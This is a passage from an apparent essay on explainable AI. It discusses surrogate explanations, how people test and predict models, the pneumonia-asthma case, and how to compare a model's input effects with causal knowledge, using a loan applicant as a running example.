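This is a good argument for looking beyond single tests, but surrogates depend on the same kind of evidence. If a program had tried only incomes between £20,000 and £40,000, it could have produced Nadia's rule, with the same mistake. A surrogate has the advantage when the program has run thousands of tests across the full range, but a person can get part of that advantage by choosing a few tests well. A program also couldn't learn from the loan model's outputs that changing jobs resets the years in the current job, so someone has to supply that fact.

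Páez cites short lists of if-then rules that predicted patients' risk of stroke about as well as some more complex models. But the researchers trained these lists directly on patient data, so the lists did not imitate another model. They are better evidence for Rudin's view that people should use a simple model instead of a complex one when it is accurate enough.

### The case for useful simplifications

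Some critics argue that surrogates provide only rationalisations, which make people feel that they understand a system when they don't. A surrogate calculates its outputs differently from the original model, and the two sometimes disagree. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both points but argues that surrogates can still give people real understanding. Scientists often gain understanding from models they know to be false. The ideal gas law, for example, treats gas molecules as if they didn't attract one another. Physicists have a more accurate equation, but the ideal gas law is easier to use and works well over a known range.

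Fleisher's main example is LIME, a popular program that explains one output at a time. It makes many altered copies of an input, runs the original model on them, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula shows which parts of the input matter in similar cases. Fleisher identifies three benefits that LIME shares with good scientific simplifications. It is easy to follow. By giving some parts of the input no weight, it indicates that they make no important difference. It also leaves out some real influences so that people can concentrate on the ones they care about. Biologists do something similar when they use a model with an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats share food.

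For a card customer who earns £30,000, a straight line fitted to nearby incomes would have a slope of 0.3, which is exactly right. For someone who earns £80,000, the slope would be zero, so income would appear not to matter. Small changes in that income wouldn't affect the limit, but halving it would lower the limit by £3,000. The slope can also depend on which incomes count as nearby, even when the ranges are centred on the same income. For ranges centred on £40,000, a line fitted to incomes between £30,000 and £50,000 has a slope of 0.3, while one fitted evenly to incomes between zero and £80,000 has a slope of about 0.21.

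Fleisher acknowledges that methods often disagree about which inputs mattered most, and that people can deliberately fool some of them. He regards these as problems for researchers to solve rather than reasons to abandon surrogates. But his comparison with the gas law works only if users know where a surrogate stops being accurate, and the customer who earns £80,000 might never learn that "income has no effect" applies only to small changes. In one respect, though, surrogates are easier to defend than many scientific models, because anyone with access to the original model can rerun it to check them.

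### The explanation game

Whether a simplification is useful depends on what a person wants to know. David Watson and the philosopher Luciano Floridi build this into a theoretical procedure they call the explanation game. In the game, Alice wants to know why a model gave one output rather than another. She tells her helper, Bob, which alternative interests her, what terms she can understand and what decision she has to make. Bob, who can run the model as often as he likes, builds a simpler model in her terms. She then asks him what-if questions until she feels able to answer them herself.

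They score the explanation on three measures:

- **Accuracy:** how closely Bob's simpler model matches the original.
- **Simplicity:** how well Alice can predict what Bob's model will do.
- **Relevance:** how much the explanation helps her make a good decision.

Under certain conditions, the game leads to a set of explanations that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. Alice can then choose among them, but there may be none that is good enough for her purposes.

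Relevance matters because two explanations can tie on the other measures. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy, and turns Alice down because she is neither. One explanation is that the bank lends only to wealthy people, and another is that it lends only to white people. They are equally simple, and each is wrong about one of the four possible kinds of applicant. But Alice would learn only from the second that she might have grounds to sue. Here the complete rule, "white or wealthy", is more accurate than either and barely harder to understand, but with a more complicated model Bob would have to leave something out.

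The game requires a lot of Alice, who must have precise preferences and update her beliefs perfectly on new evidence. Watson and Floridi respond that idealised assumptions are useful in theories, and that in practice Alice could be a group of people using software. A more serious problem is that Bob is on Alice's side, whereas the person who explains a loan refusal often works for the lender.

### Does a rule explain why?

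In *Causal-Manipulationist Approaches to Explaining Machine Learning*, Durán criticises both Buijsman's account and the explanation game. He grants that they make progress on how an algorithm generates an output, but thinks they fall short as scientific explanations because they do not adequately address questions about why. In the card model, for example, Nadia would learn from a perfect rule that the limit stops rising at £15,000, but not why there is a cap. The issuer might have imposed it, or the model might have learned it from past customers, none of whom had a higher limit.

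Buijsman can reply that the rule does explain some things, such as why someone who earns £80,000 gets a limit of £15,000 rather than the £12,000 they would get if they earned £40,000. His account also allows rules about how models learn, like the one about shortcuts. If retraining the model on customers with higher limits removed the cap, this would be evidence that the cap came from the data. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, similarly argues that explanations should consider contrasts between models and between datasets, as well as between inputs. But he denies that every explanation needs a contrast, so he would reject part of Buijsman's definition. Nadia can't retrain the model, and she can't find out where the cap came from by changing her entries.

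Watson and Floridi can reply that they want to explain the algorithm, not the part of the world it makes predictions about. That answers someone who asks what causes loan defaults, but not someone who asks why the algorithm has a cap. Durán also asks which relations of dependence are explanatory, and a rule that fits every test so far may still describe the wrong ones. The best defence is to test the rule where a rival rule would give a different answer, as Nadia could at £60,000.

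Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Páez thinks explanations must be true and surrogates are always false, so he prefers to say that surrogates provide understanding. Woodward's definition requires only approximate truth, which a good surrogate can achieve.

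## Do people who probe a system learn to predict it?

A test at £80,000 would have exposed the flaw in Nadia's rule for the credit card, but she would have had to think of it. People often choose tests that would come out the same way whether or not their idea is right. They usually find the right answer anyway in small systems. Less is known about how well they do with AI models, because most experiments show people explanations of a model rather than letting them set its inputs.

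### Looking for a yes

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason published an experiment that became the standard example of poor testing. He told people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. They announced the rule when they felt sure of it. A typical participant might guess "numbers going up by two" and try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sets fitted, so the participant would announce the guess. Wason's rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have revealed the mistake, because those numbers fit the rule but not the guess.

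Psychologists call this habit positive testing, which means trying cases that should get a yes if the guess is right. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha argued in 1987 that people who test this way do risk being proved wrong. If Wason's rule had been "numbers below ten", for example, 8, 10, 12 would have got a no. The test didn't reveal the mistake because the guess was narrower than the actual rule, so every sequence that fitted the guess also fitted the rule.

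Suppose Nadia tries a second lender and guesses that it approves applicants like her who earn at least £40,000. She can test an income she expects to succeed or one she expects to fail.

| Lender's real cutoff | She enters £45,000, expecting approval | She enters £37,000, expecting refusal |
|---|---|---|
| £35,000 | Approved, so her guess survives | Approved, so her guess is wrong |
| £50,000 | Declined, so her guess is wrong | Declined, so her guess survives |

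Positive tests can reveal that a guess is too generous, but not that it is too strict. Nadia doesn't know which mistake she has made, so she needs negative tests as well.

When an outcome is rare, someone who can run only one kind of test will often do better with positive tests, which try cases where they expect the outcome to occur. Suppose a fraud detector flags 10 of every 100 orders. A shopkeeper also predicts 10 flags, but only 5 of her predictions are correct. If she tests an order she expects the detector to flag, she has a 50% chance of finding an error in her guess. If she tests one she expects it to pass, the chance is 5 in 90, or about 6%.

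People who want something from a system have another reason to look for inputs it will approve. In *Outcome-Explorer*, Hoque and Mueller (2021) interviewed ten people about online services such as credit card approval. Eight described repeatedly changing their entries to get a favourable decision and trying to understand the algorithm from the results. This is a sensible way to get a credit card, but someone who stops at the first approval has found one combination that works and may not know which changes mattered or how much smaller they could have been.

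### Choosing tests on a small system

In *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected* (2014), Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis studied how people choose tests when they can see the rival explanations. They recruited 105 people online to work out the wiring of simple computer chips. Each chip had three parts, and the screen displayed two possible wiring diagrams, one of which was correct. Participants switched on a part, saw which other parts came on, and repeated this as often as they liked before choosing a diagram. Each connection worked 80% of the time, and no part came on by itself. A correct choice could earn a bonus of up to a dollar, less ten cents for every test.

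Suppose that in the first diagram A switches on B, and B switches on C. In the second, A switches on both B and C. Switching on B is the better test, because C can then come on only if the first diagram is right. Switching on A is tempting because it should light up the whole chip, but it reveals little because that should happen under either diagram.

Coenen and colleagues measured the value of a test by its expected information gain, which is how much it should reduce the learner's uncertainty on average:

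$$EIG(a)=H(G)-\sum_{y}P(y\mid a)\,H(G\mid a,y)$$

Here a is the test, y is a possible result, and H(G) is the uncertainty about which diagram is right. When two diagrams are equally likely, H(G) is one bit. For the two diagrams above, the formula gives these values.

| First test | Expected information gain | Chance of then choosing the right diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on A | 0.12 bits | 58% |
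| Switch on B | 0.61 bits | 90% |
| Switch on C | 0 bits | 50% |

Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003) argued in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions* that people learning such systems choose tests for the information they expect to gain. Coenen and colleagues found only partial support for this. The choices of most participants fitted a mixture of seeking information and positive testing, which here meant switching on the part that should set off the most connections. Participants chose the correct diagram 87% of the time, after an average of only 1.6 tests, and those who leaned towards seeking information were more accurate.

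Positive testing put these participants at only a small disadvantage. A perfect reasoner who used it would have been right 85% of the time after one test, compared with 92% for the most informative test. In a second experiment with 122 people, Coenen and colleagues gave some participants chips on which the difference was much larger (62% against 91%), and others chips on which the two methods worked about equally well. Everyone then moved on to chips from the first experiment. Those who had started with the larger difference now chose more informative tests, so positive testing seems to be a habit that people can drop when it works badly.

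Having both diagrams on the screen helped them notice this. If every part lit up and that was consistent with both diagrams, they could see that the test hadn't ruled out either one. In Wason's task and in Nadia's, the learner has one guess and no list of alternatives, so a run of yeses looks like success.

### Choosing a test and watching one

In four experiments reported in *The Advantage of Timely Intervention*, Lagnado and Sloman (2004) had people learn about a chain of causes, either by intervening or by observing, and then pick the causal model most likely to have produced what they saw. People who intervened chose correctly more often, and the extra information from intervening didn't explain their advantage. Sobel and Sommerville (2010) cite this and similar work in the introduction to a paper on children's causal learning, where they write that adults learn better from their own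 actions than from the same data when they don't know which actions produced it.

That comparison leaves out people who watch someone else's test and know exactly what that person changed. *Children's Use of Interventions to Learn Causal Structure* comes closer to covering them. It found that children from the age of six or seven could work out a causal chain from their own tests, and that those who chose more informative tests drew more correct conclusions. In a second experiment, children who neither chose nor carried out the tests did just as well, but the quality of the tests no longer predicted how well they did, so they may have been learning in a different way.

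If adults who test AI models are similar, a lender could teach Nadia as much with a few well-chosen demonstrations as with a form she can experiment with. But the lender would then choose what she learns, and could leave out anything it wanted to hide.

Choosing good tests is also not enough if people forget the results. In *Conservative Forgetful Scholars*, Bramley, Lagnado and Speekenbrink paid people to work out causal systems through a long series of tests. The successful participants chose informative tests but forgot much of the evidence from earlier ones. They partly made up for this by staying close to the conclusions they had already stated, which is reasonable because those conclusions summarise the forgotten evidence. However, an early mistake can then survive later evidence against it. Nadia can avoid the problem by writing down each set of entries and its output.

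Some systems also require a test that people may not think of. Bramley and colleagues describe a chain in which A affects B and B affects C. To find out whether A also affects C directly, a learner has to switch on A while holding B off. Otherwise, C may come on because B did. A form with separate boxes makes this easy, since changing one entry doesn't change the others.

In another respect, these experiments are easier than testing an AI model. The learner has to discover which parts affect which, and according to Bramley and colleagues there are 25 possible networks with three parts and 29,281 with five. With an AI model, the direction is already known, because the inputs affect the output. Five yes-or-no inputs allow only 32 possible answers about which ones matter, but over four billion possible rules for turning them into a yes or a no. The chip experiments are therefore better evidence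 that Nadia could find out which inputs matter than that she could work out how they combine. The participants who were right 87% of the time also had only two diagrams to choose between, so that figure doesn't indicate how often she would be right.

### Using a system for weeks

Experience alone doesn't seem to correct a wrong idea of how a system works. *How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) describes a six-week study in a university's human resources department. Screens outside four managers' offices showed a program's estimate of whether each manager was free, on a scale from red to green. The program used signals such as typing and the sound of talking. The researchers repeatedly interviewed eight of the managers' staff about how they thought the program worked.

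The staff got better at judging which signals the program used. They began with long lists of possible signals and later dropped many of them, while the number of correct signals on the lists stayed at about two. Some of their reasoning was still poor. One person ruled out sound, which the program did use, because the display hadn't changed during a conversation she had in her manager's office. Her test showed only that talking made no visible difference on that occasion.

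Their broader theories of how the program worked barely changed. One person believed throughout that the manager set the display by hand. When the display was red but the manager was free, this person assumed the manager had finished a task and forgotten to press the key. This person's screen, like some of the others, also listed the signals that had contributed most to the current estimate, and they took the list as the manager's justification for the chosen colour. A belief that can be made to fit any result won't change until the person commits to a prediction that could fail.

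The radio listeners in the study by Kulesza and colleagues also learned little from using the recommender, as their test scores showed, but they became more confident that they understood it. Among those who had only the lesson on the controls, average confidence in their account of how it chose songs rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7 in five days. By then, they were about as confident as the people who had learned how it worked, even though those people still scored higher on the test.

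Neither group of users was trying to test anything, and many things changed at once from one output to the next, so these studies provide little evidence about deliberate tests.

### Control without extra information

Studies have had mixed results on whether people understand an AI system better when they can interact with its explanations, as designers often assume. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues cite two experiments. In a 2019 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, adjustable explanations improved understanding but took more time. In a 2022 experiment by Bove and colleagues, an interactive display improved only satisfaction. Kölmel, Becker and colleagues also point out that many such comparisons are flawed because people with an interactive display can usually get more information from it, so any benefit might come from the information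 rather than the control.

In their own experiment, run in Karlsruhe and published in 2026, they tried to separate the two. They gave 64 students on technical courses 30 minutes to learn how a model classified cases with five numerical inputs, labelled A to E. Only A, B and C affected the classification. The labels had no meaning, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about loans or medicine.

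Participants could pick any of ten cases and press a button, as often as they liked, to see ten slightly altered versions that would get the opposite classification. The changes were of the kind that Wachter and colleagues proposed. One group always got the standard search for these versions. For a second group, the computer randomly varied how readily the search changed each input, and sometimes excluded an input altogether. A third group controlled these settings with sliders.

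Afterwards, participants said which inputs mattered, predicted the classification of new cases, and chose the change most likely to reverse a classification.

| Measure (average) | Standard search | Random settings | Own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding, tested (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Understanding, self-rated (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
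| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

The students with sliders explored more than those with the standard search, but they learned no more and found the task more demanding and frustrating. They often used the sliders to exclude inputs, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as a way to make the task manageable. Those with random settings spent the longest on each case, perhaps because they were looking for a pattern in the settings.

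The study can't rule out a small benefit from control. Each group had only about 21 people, and their scores varied enough to hide a half-point advantage. The task may also have been too easy for control to make much difference. More importantly for Nadia, the sliders adjusted the search for explanations, not the inputs, and participants couldn't enter their own cases to see what the model did with them. The result is therefore evidence against giving people more settings, but it doesn't show whether they would learn more by running their own tests.

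The self-ratings were a poor guide to what people had learned, and the people with the least control felt that they understood the most. Kölmel and colleagues connect this with the illusion of understanding that Rozenblit and Keil found for everyday devices, and with work by Chromik and Butz in which laypeople overrated their understanding of AI explanations, especially when they had less information. Another, simpler explanation is that participants rated how well they understood the application's algorithm, and the application with sliders had more in it to understand.

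The students never had to decide whether to accept the model's classifications, so the experiment offers no evidence about reliance.

### Predicting an output and changing it

Two larger experiments from 2026 come from the same team in Singapore. In the first, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (*Rules or Weights?*, 2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify either wines or mushrooms. Each case had six inputs, such as a wine's alcohol content and acidity. Some participants were given weights as an explanation, meaning numbers to multiply the inputs by before adding up the results. Others were given rules as a small decision tree, and a third group was given a mixture. The explanations matched the network in 90% of cases.

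Each person first made 40 predictions, learning the network's answer after each one. The explanation was visible for some predictions and hidden for others. People given rules did much better when they could see them, at 79% against 64% for mushrooms and 75% against 64% for wines, where guessing would give 50%. People given weights did about as well from memory as when they could see them. Rules have to be remembered almost exactly, including their thresholds and branches, but people who forget the weights can still remember roughly that more alcohol pushes the answer one way.

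Participants then had to change one input so that the network would give the opposite answer. They succeeded much less often, and for wines they managed it 44% of the time with weights and 27% with rules. Someone who can predict a model's outputs may therefore still not know how to change them, and Nadia needs both skills to know what would get her a loan.

Interviews with 24 students suggest that some attempts failed because people repeated a change they had made to an earlier case, such as raising the alcohol content, which might not work for the new one. Using a computer model of how people reason, Bin Rawshan and colleagues attributed about 43% of the attempts with rules to this habit. They inferred that figure from people's choices rather than by asking about each attempt. People may also have changed the input too little. Simulated users succeeded more often when they went well past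 the explanation's threshold, which suggests that the network's own threshold often differed substantially from it.

In this part of the experiment, participants chose an input and gave it a new value, as Nadia does, but they didn't see the network's response. Nadia would see at once that raising her income by £2,000 wasn't enough, and could try £4,000. The low success rates therefore show how hard it is to get a what-if question right on the first attempt, rather than how much people learn from a series of attempts.

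### Learning from cases that someone else picked

The second experiment in *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) shows what people do without any explanation. The 335 participants predicted an AI model's classifications from five inputs, using data on wines, forests or people's incomes. One group saw only the inputs. A second group also saw how important each input had been to the model's answer, and a third saw this as well as the direction in which each input had pushed the answer. In each of two sessions, participants practised on ten cases with feedback and then predicted 36 more outputs, half of them with any explanation hidden.

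In interviews with 20 students before the main experiment, those without explanations said they picked out a few inputs that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. One decided from a single earlier wine that acidity was unimportant. In the main experiment, people without explanations made choices that fitted the same strategy. The strategy goes wrong when an input matters only in some cases, as income did for Tom, who also needed high savings.

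People who had practised with explanations generally did better than those who hadn't, even after the explanations were removed. The kind of explanation also affected how they reasoned. Those who saw the direction of each input's influence added up the influences, while those who saw only each input's importance used several strategies. A few of the latter looked for patterns in the importance scores and ignored the inputs' values. About one in seven participants seemed to be guessing.

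Nobody in this experiment could change an input. Each new case differed from the last in several ways at once, so people without explanations had to work out from a handful of cases which differences mattered, like someone reading a lender's records. Explanations made this easier for the others, and so would a test in which only one input changed. The experiment therefore gives good reason to expect that such tests would help, but it doesn't measure by how much.

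Hoque and Mueller come closer to measuring this. They built a tool that lets people change a model's inputs and immediately see how its output changes. Their 18 non-expert participants cut their changes to inputs that had no effect by 47% in number and 36% in size, which suggests that they had learned which inputs to leave alone. But the tool also displayed a diagram of how the inputs were connected to the output and to one another, so the participants could have learned this from the diagram instead of from their tests. Leaving an input alone is also easier than predicting an output.

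### Conditions that make prediction easier

A model with few inputs should be easier to learn, because there are fewer combinations to try and less to remember. The direct evidence for this is fairly weak. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated people predicting models with one to nine inputs, predictions without explanations became less accurate as inputs were added, but real people might behave differently. In their experiment with wines and mushrooms, explanations that used three of the inputs worked about as well as explanations that used all six. This suggests that shortening an explanation won't necessarily make a model easier to predict. It doesn't show that the number of inputs is unimportant, because the network had six inputs in both cases.

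A model should also be easier to predict if its output changes gradually with its inputs. If a credit limit rises steadily with income, tests at £30,000 and £40,000 give a good idea of the limit at £35,000. Those tests would not reveal a sudden jump between the two incomes. The wine results offer some support, because wine quality depended on the inputs in a fairly simple, additive way. People with weights predicted the wines correctly 72% of the time from memory. For mushrooms, where the relationships were less regular, people with weights were correct only 66% of the time, even with the explanation in front of them. But wines and mushrooms differ in other ways, and no experiment here changed only the smoothness of a model.

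The evidence that feedback on predictions helps is also indirect. Every participant in both experiments by Bin Rawshan's team received feedback during practice, so neither experiment had a comparison group without it. The simulated people improved over their first few practice cases and then levelled off. The office workers and radio listeners didn't have to predict anything and then learn the answer, and they kept most of their mistakes, the office workers for weeks and the radio listeners for days.

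Nadia can supply her own feedback by writing down what she expects before each test. This takes almost no effort and makes a failed prediction hard to explain away. It won't help much if she tests only familiar cases, because a wrong rule can predict those too, as some people's did in the study by Baer and colleagues. So some of her predictions should be about entries her rule has never covered, and some should be refusals.

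## When does the user's picture agree with what is known about the world?

Suppose Nadia has tested the loan model thoroughly and her predictions keep coming true. To judge whether the model's behaviour makes sense, she has to compare it with her background causal knowledge. Her tests support claims about entries on a form, such as "entering a higher income makes approval more likely", while her background knowledge supports claims about people and money, such as "having a higher income makes a person more likely to repay". Either kind of claim can be true without the other, so she has to compare them carefully.

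### What makes the comparison fair

Each input has to stand for something real. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), studied hospital records in which 91% of patients had a heart rate of zero. Zero meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal, and the records contained no rates between 40 and 120. Changing the entry from 0 to 80 would describe a patient unlike any in the records, so comparing the result with what doctors know about hearts that beat 80 times a minute would make no sense. Páez makes the more general point that a model's features need not correspond to anything outside its input data.

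The model also has to predict the outcome that the user knows about. Nadia's beliefs may be about who eventually repays a loan, while the lender's model predicts who will miss a payment in the first year. Someone with no job but enough savings to last a year could be a poor risk by her standard and a good one by the model's.

Sometimes an input is an effect of the outcome rather than a cause. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) describes a teacher who uses students' grades to estimate how many hours they studied. A higher grade raises the estimate, but adding five points to a student's grade doesn't change how long the student studied. Nothing is wrong with such a model, but the teacher should check it against the belief that studying raises grades, not look for a way that grades cause past studying.

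Finally, the background knowledge has to be sound. A computer can propose causal links from data, but these may be no more trustworthy than the model under test. Buijsman's *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* describes a method that uses neural networks to find such links. In 100 runs on the same data, the method found one genuine link 54 times and reversed its direction 35 times. In 95 of the runs, it also reported a link that didn't exist. People can go wrong in a different way, because they can think of a reason for almost anything. The model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the hospital records showed the risk of dying from pneumonia jumping at 67 and again at 86. They suggest that retirement may explain the first jump and that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, but they admit that both jumps could be accidents of the data. If Nadia thinks of a reason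 only after seeing a result, her picture will always agree with what she believes. Writing down her expectations before each test helps here too.

### The asthma patients

Caruana and colleagues describe a large research project from the mid-1990s that studied whether machine learning could estimate each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of records, a network had an 86% chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each input a weight and adds up the results.

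Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. This contradicts medical knowledge, but it was true of the patients in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients.

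Some invented figures show why the rule was dangerous. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die when they receive intensive care, and that 20% would die if the hospital sent them home. Since nearly all of those in the records received intensive care, an accurate model learns that

$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma}) \approx 0.05$$

But a doctor deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know that

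$$P(\text{death}\mid\text{asthma},\,do(\text{sent home})) = 0.20$$

If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, its asthma patients lose the treatment that made the prediction true, and four times as many of them die. Testing the model on more past records wouldn't reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in those records went to intensive care too. Asthma was a shortcut that predicted survival only while hospitals kept treating asthma patients the same way.

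The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by removing the asthma input, but decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia had also received extra care, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

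Changing the inputs could also have revealed such patterns. If a network had learned the asthma rule, switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" would have lowered the predicted risk for many patients. Changing one input at a time could still miss a pattern that depends on two inputs together, like Tom's income and savings.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 1,542 died, using 46 inputs for each patient. The model adds up a separate curve for each input and a few terms for pairs of inputs, so doctors can inspect every part. It was slightly more accurate than the less readable methods they tried. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also predicted a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive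 care, but they had not yet confirmed this.

Whether such a model is wrong depends on its use. Caruana (2022) describes a pneumonia model with the same asthma pattern as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to make treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually receive, and with that care, asthma patients are at lower risk. The medical knowledge that seemed to contradict the model was about how dangerous the illness is without special care. A doctor who knew the hospitals' admission habits could have predicted the asthma rule. When a test result conflicts with what a user knows, it is worth checking what outcome the model predicts before concluding that the model is wrong.

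### Which parts of the picture to compare

The simplest check is to compare the inputs that affect the output with the factors that affect the outcome. This can mislead when two inputs carry nearly the same information. A lender's model might not use income, for example, because it already uses the tax a person pays. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing an input and retraining their model would change the curves for related inputs. So if changing an input has no effect on the output, that is only weak evidence that the model leaves out the factor the input measures.

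The direction of an effect is often the most useful thing to compare, because people often know whether something helps or harms without knowing by how much. The asthma rule stood out because its direction was wrong. If the model had only understated the danger of asthma, doctors might not have noticed.

To compare sizes, the user needs to know what the model's numbers mean. The pneumonia model works in points, and each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, enough to raise a 10% risk of death to about 23%. A doctor with enough experience could judge whether that is plausible. Nadia knows that a higher income helps people repay, but she probably doesn't know how much an extra £1,000 should reduce the risk of default. She therefore can't tell whether the model gives income too much weight.

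Interactions are the hardest to judge, because people may have no expectations about them. Among patients without cancer, the pneumonia model's estimated risk rises with age, as doctors would expect. But in the part of the model that combines age with cancer, the risk is highest for the youngest patients and lower for those who develop cancer later. Caruana and colleagues think this probably reflects the difference between childhood and adult cancers. Someone who knew only that age and cancer are both dangerous might have thought the pattern was a mistake.

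### Raising an income on a form and in life

A real change in income usually changes other inputs too, such as years in the current job. Suppose a lender calculates a score by adding income to twice savings, both in thousands of pounds, and each extra £1,000 the applicant earns leads to an extra £300 of savings.

| Change | Effect through income | Effect through savings | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
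| Raise income by 10 on the form | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Raise income by 10 in life | 10 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 16 |

The first result is the direct effect of income on the score and the second is its total effect, so both are correct even though they differ. Someone who expected the score to rise by 16 and saw it rise by 10 on the form might wrongly conclude that the lender undervalues income.

This difference matters for advice to applicants. If an applicant who needs 16 more points changes only the income box, she will conclude that she has to earn another £16,000, although a raise of £10,000 would be enough once her savings had grown. In 2021, Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera criticised advice based on the smallest change to an applicant's entries, as in the method of Wachter and colleagues. They argued that such advice tells people what their entries would have to be, but not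 how to get there. They proposed searching for the smallest set of actions that would lead to an approval, using a causal model to work out what else each action would change.

The causal model then has to be right. If each extra £1,000 of income really added only £100 of savings, the £10,000 raise would add 12 points and the applicant would get another refusal.

Direct and total effects can even have opposite signs. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, invented a world in which parents' income P determines a school's funding F, and both affect graduates' starting salary S. Apart from some random variation, the equations are

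$$F = 2P^3, \qquad S = F - P^2$$

If P rises from 0.5 to 1, funding rises from 0.25 to 2 and the salary rises from 0 to 1. If funding stays at 0.25, the same rise in P lowers the salary from 0 to −0.75. A model whose prediction falls when only P rises would therefore be right, but it would surprise somebody who knows that children of richer parents earn more in this world.

Zhao and Hastie found a similar reversal in data on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. Homes further from the main employment centres tended to be more expensive. But when they changed only the distance in a model trained on the data, greater distance lowered the predicted price, mostly for homes very close to the city. They suggest that buyers will pay more to live near the centre if all else is equal, but that other factors, such as higher crime, make central areas cheaper overall.

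Much of people's everyday knowledge is about total effects, because they rarely see one thing change while everything else stays the same. Nadia therefore needs to ask what she would expect if two borrowers had different incomes but the same savings, debts and job history. Alternatively, she can change the related entries together. Loftus and colleagues plot both kinds of effect, using a separate causal model of how the inputs affect one another. Hoque and Mueller's tool lets people do something similar by hand. When a user changes one input, the tool updates the inputs that depend on it, unless the user has also fixed their values.

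Some combinations of inputs are impossible, such as an age and a date of birth that don't match, so users can't use background knowledge to determine what the output should be for these combinations.

### Pregnant men

Other combinations can be entered but hardly ever occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticises a common way to measure an input's importance, which is to shuffle its values among the cases and see how much less accurate the model becomes. Shuffling pregnancy status in medical records would produce as many pregnant men as pregnant women. The model's training data included no pregnant men, so its output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

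Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters on simulated data, where they knew the correct answer. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise. Five inputs had the same weight, and two of these were closely correlated. They trained neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 cases at a time. Shuffling made the two correlated inputs look more important than the other three with the same weight, and often more important than an input with a weight 20% larger. When none of the inputs were correlated, the rankings were correct.

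In another simulation, the outcome depended on only one of two closely correlated inputs. The random forest learned this fairly well where training data were plentiful, but for combinations far from the data, such as a high value of one input with a low value of the other, its predictions also depended on the irrelevant input. The same thing may have happened to a random forest that Loftus and colleagues trained on data from their invented world. With school funding held fixed, its predicted salary rose with parents' income, although under the true equations it should fall. That world has almost no rich parents with poorly funded schools, so the forest had few examples to learn from.

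On the other side of the dispute, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* defends setting inputs independently. It distinguishes a person's true characteristics from the values entered into the algorithm. The characteristics may be related to one another, but a tester who changes an entered value breaks its link to the person. To find out what the algorithm does, the tester needs to know only that its inputs cause its output.

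A method that accounts for links between inputs can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model has two inputs that are always both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, and its output equals the first input. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. A common method for dividing that difference between the inputs gives 0.25 to each if it accounts for the link, but gives the second input nothing if it sets the inputs independently. This would matter to Alex, who wants to know whether the bank's model uses his race. If race and postcode were closely linked, a method that accounted for the link could give race credit in a model that uses only postcode.

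The paper also reports experiments in which setting inputs independently gave more accurate results, but all of them used linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed weight. Hooker and Mentch agree that setting inputs independently causes no problems for such models, because an input has the same effect everywhere, even far from the data. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about neural networks or random forests.

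Both sides seem to be right about different questions. The output for a pregnant man is a fact about the model, and it could matter if a clerk ticks the wrong box. But it reveals little about the model's output for real patients, and doctors have no knowledge to compare it with. To compare her picture with what she knows, Nadia should mostly test combinations that real applicants might have. Strange output for a 20-year-old with 15 years in the same job is a reason to distrust the model on such an entry, but not on ordinary applicants.

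Hooker and Mentch recommend other measures of importance, such as removing an input and retraining the model, or shuffling an input's values only in ways that preserve its relationships with the other inputs. Nadia can't retrain the model, and that measure can also mislead. If two inputs carry the same information, removing either one makes little difference, so both can look unimportant.

### When a model's response matches a real effect

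So far, Nadia has used her background knowledge to judge the model. Sometimes people want to go the other way and use the model's responses to learn about the world. Zhao and Hastie point out that the formula for a partial dependence plot, the average of many customers' response curves, closely resembles a formula by Pearl for estimating real effects:

$$E[Y\mid do(X=x)] = \sum_c E[Y\mid X=x,\,C=c]\;P(C=c)$$

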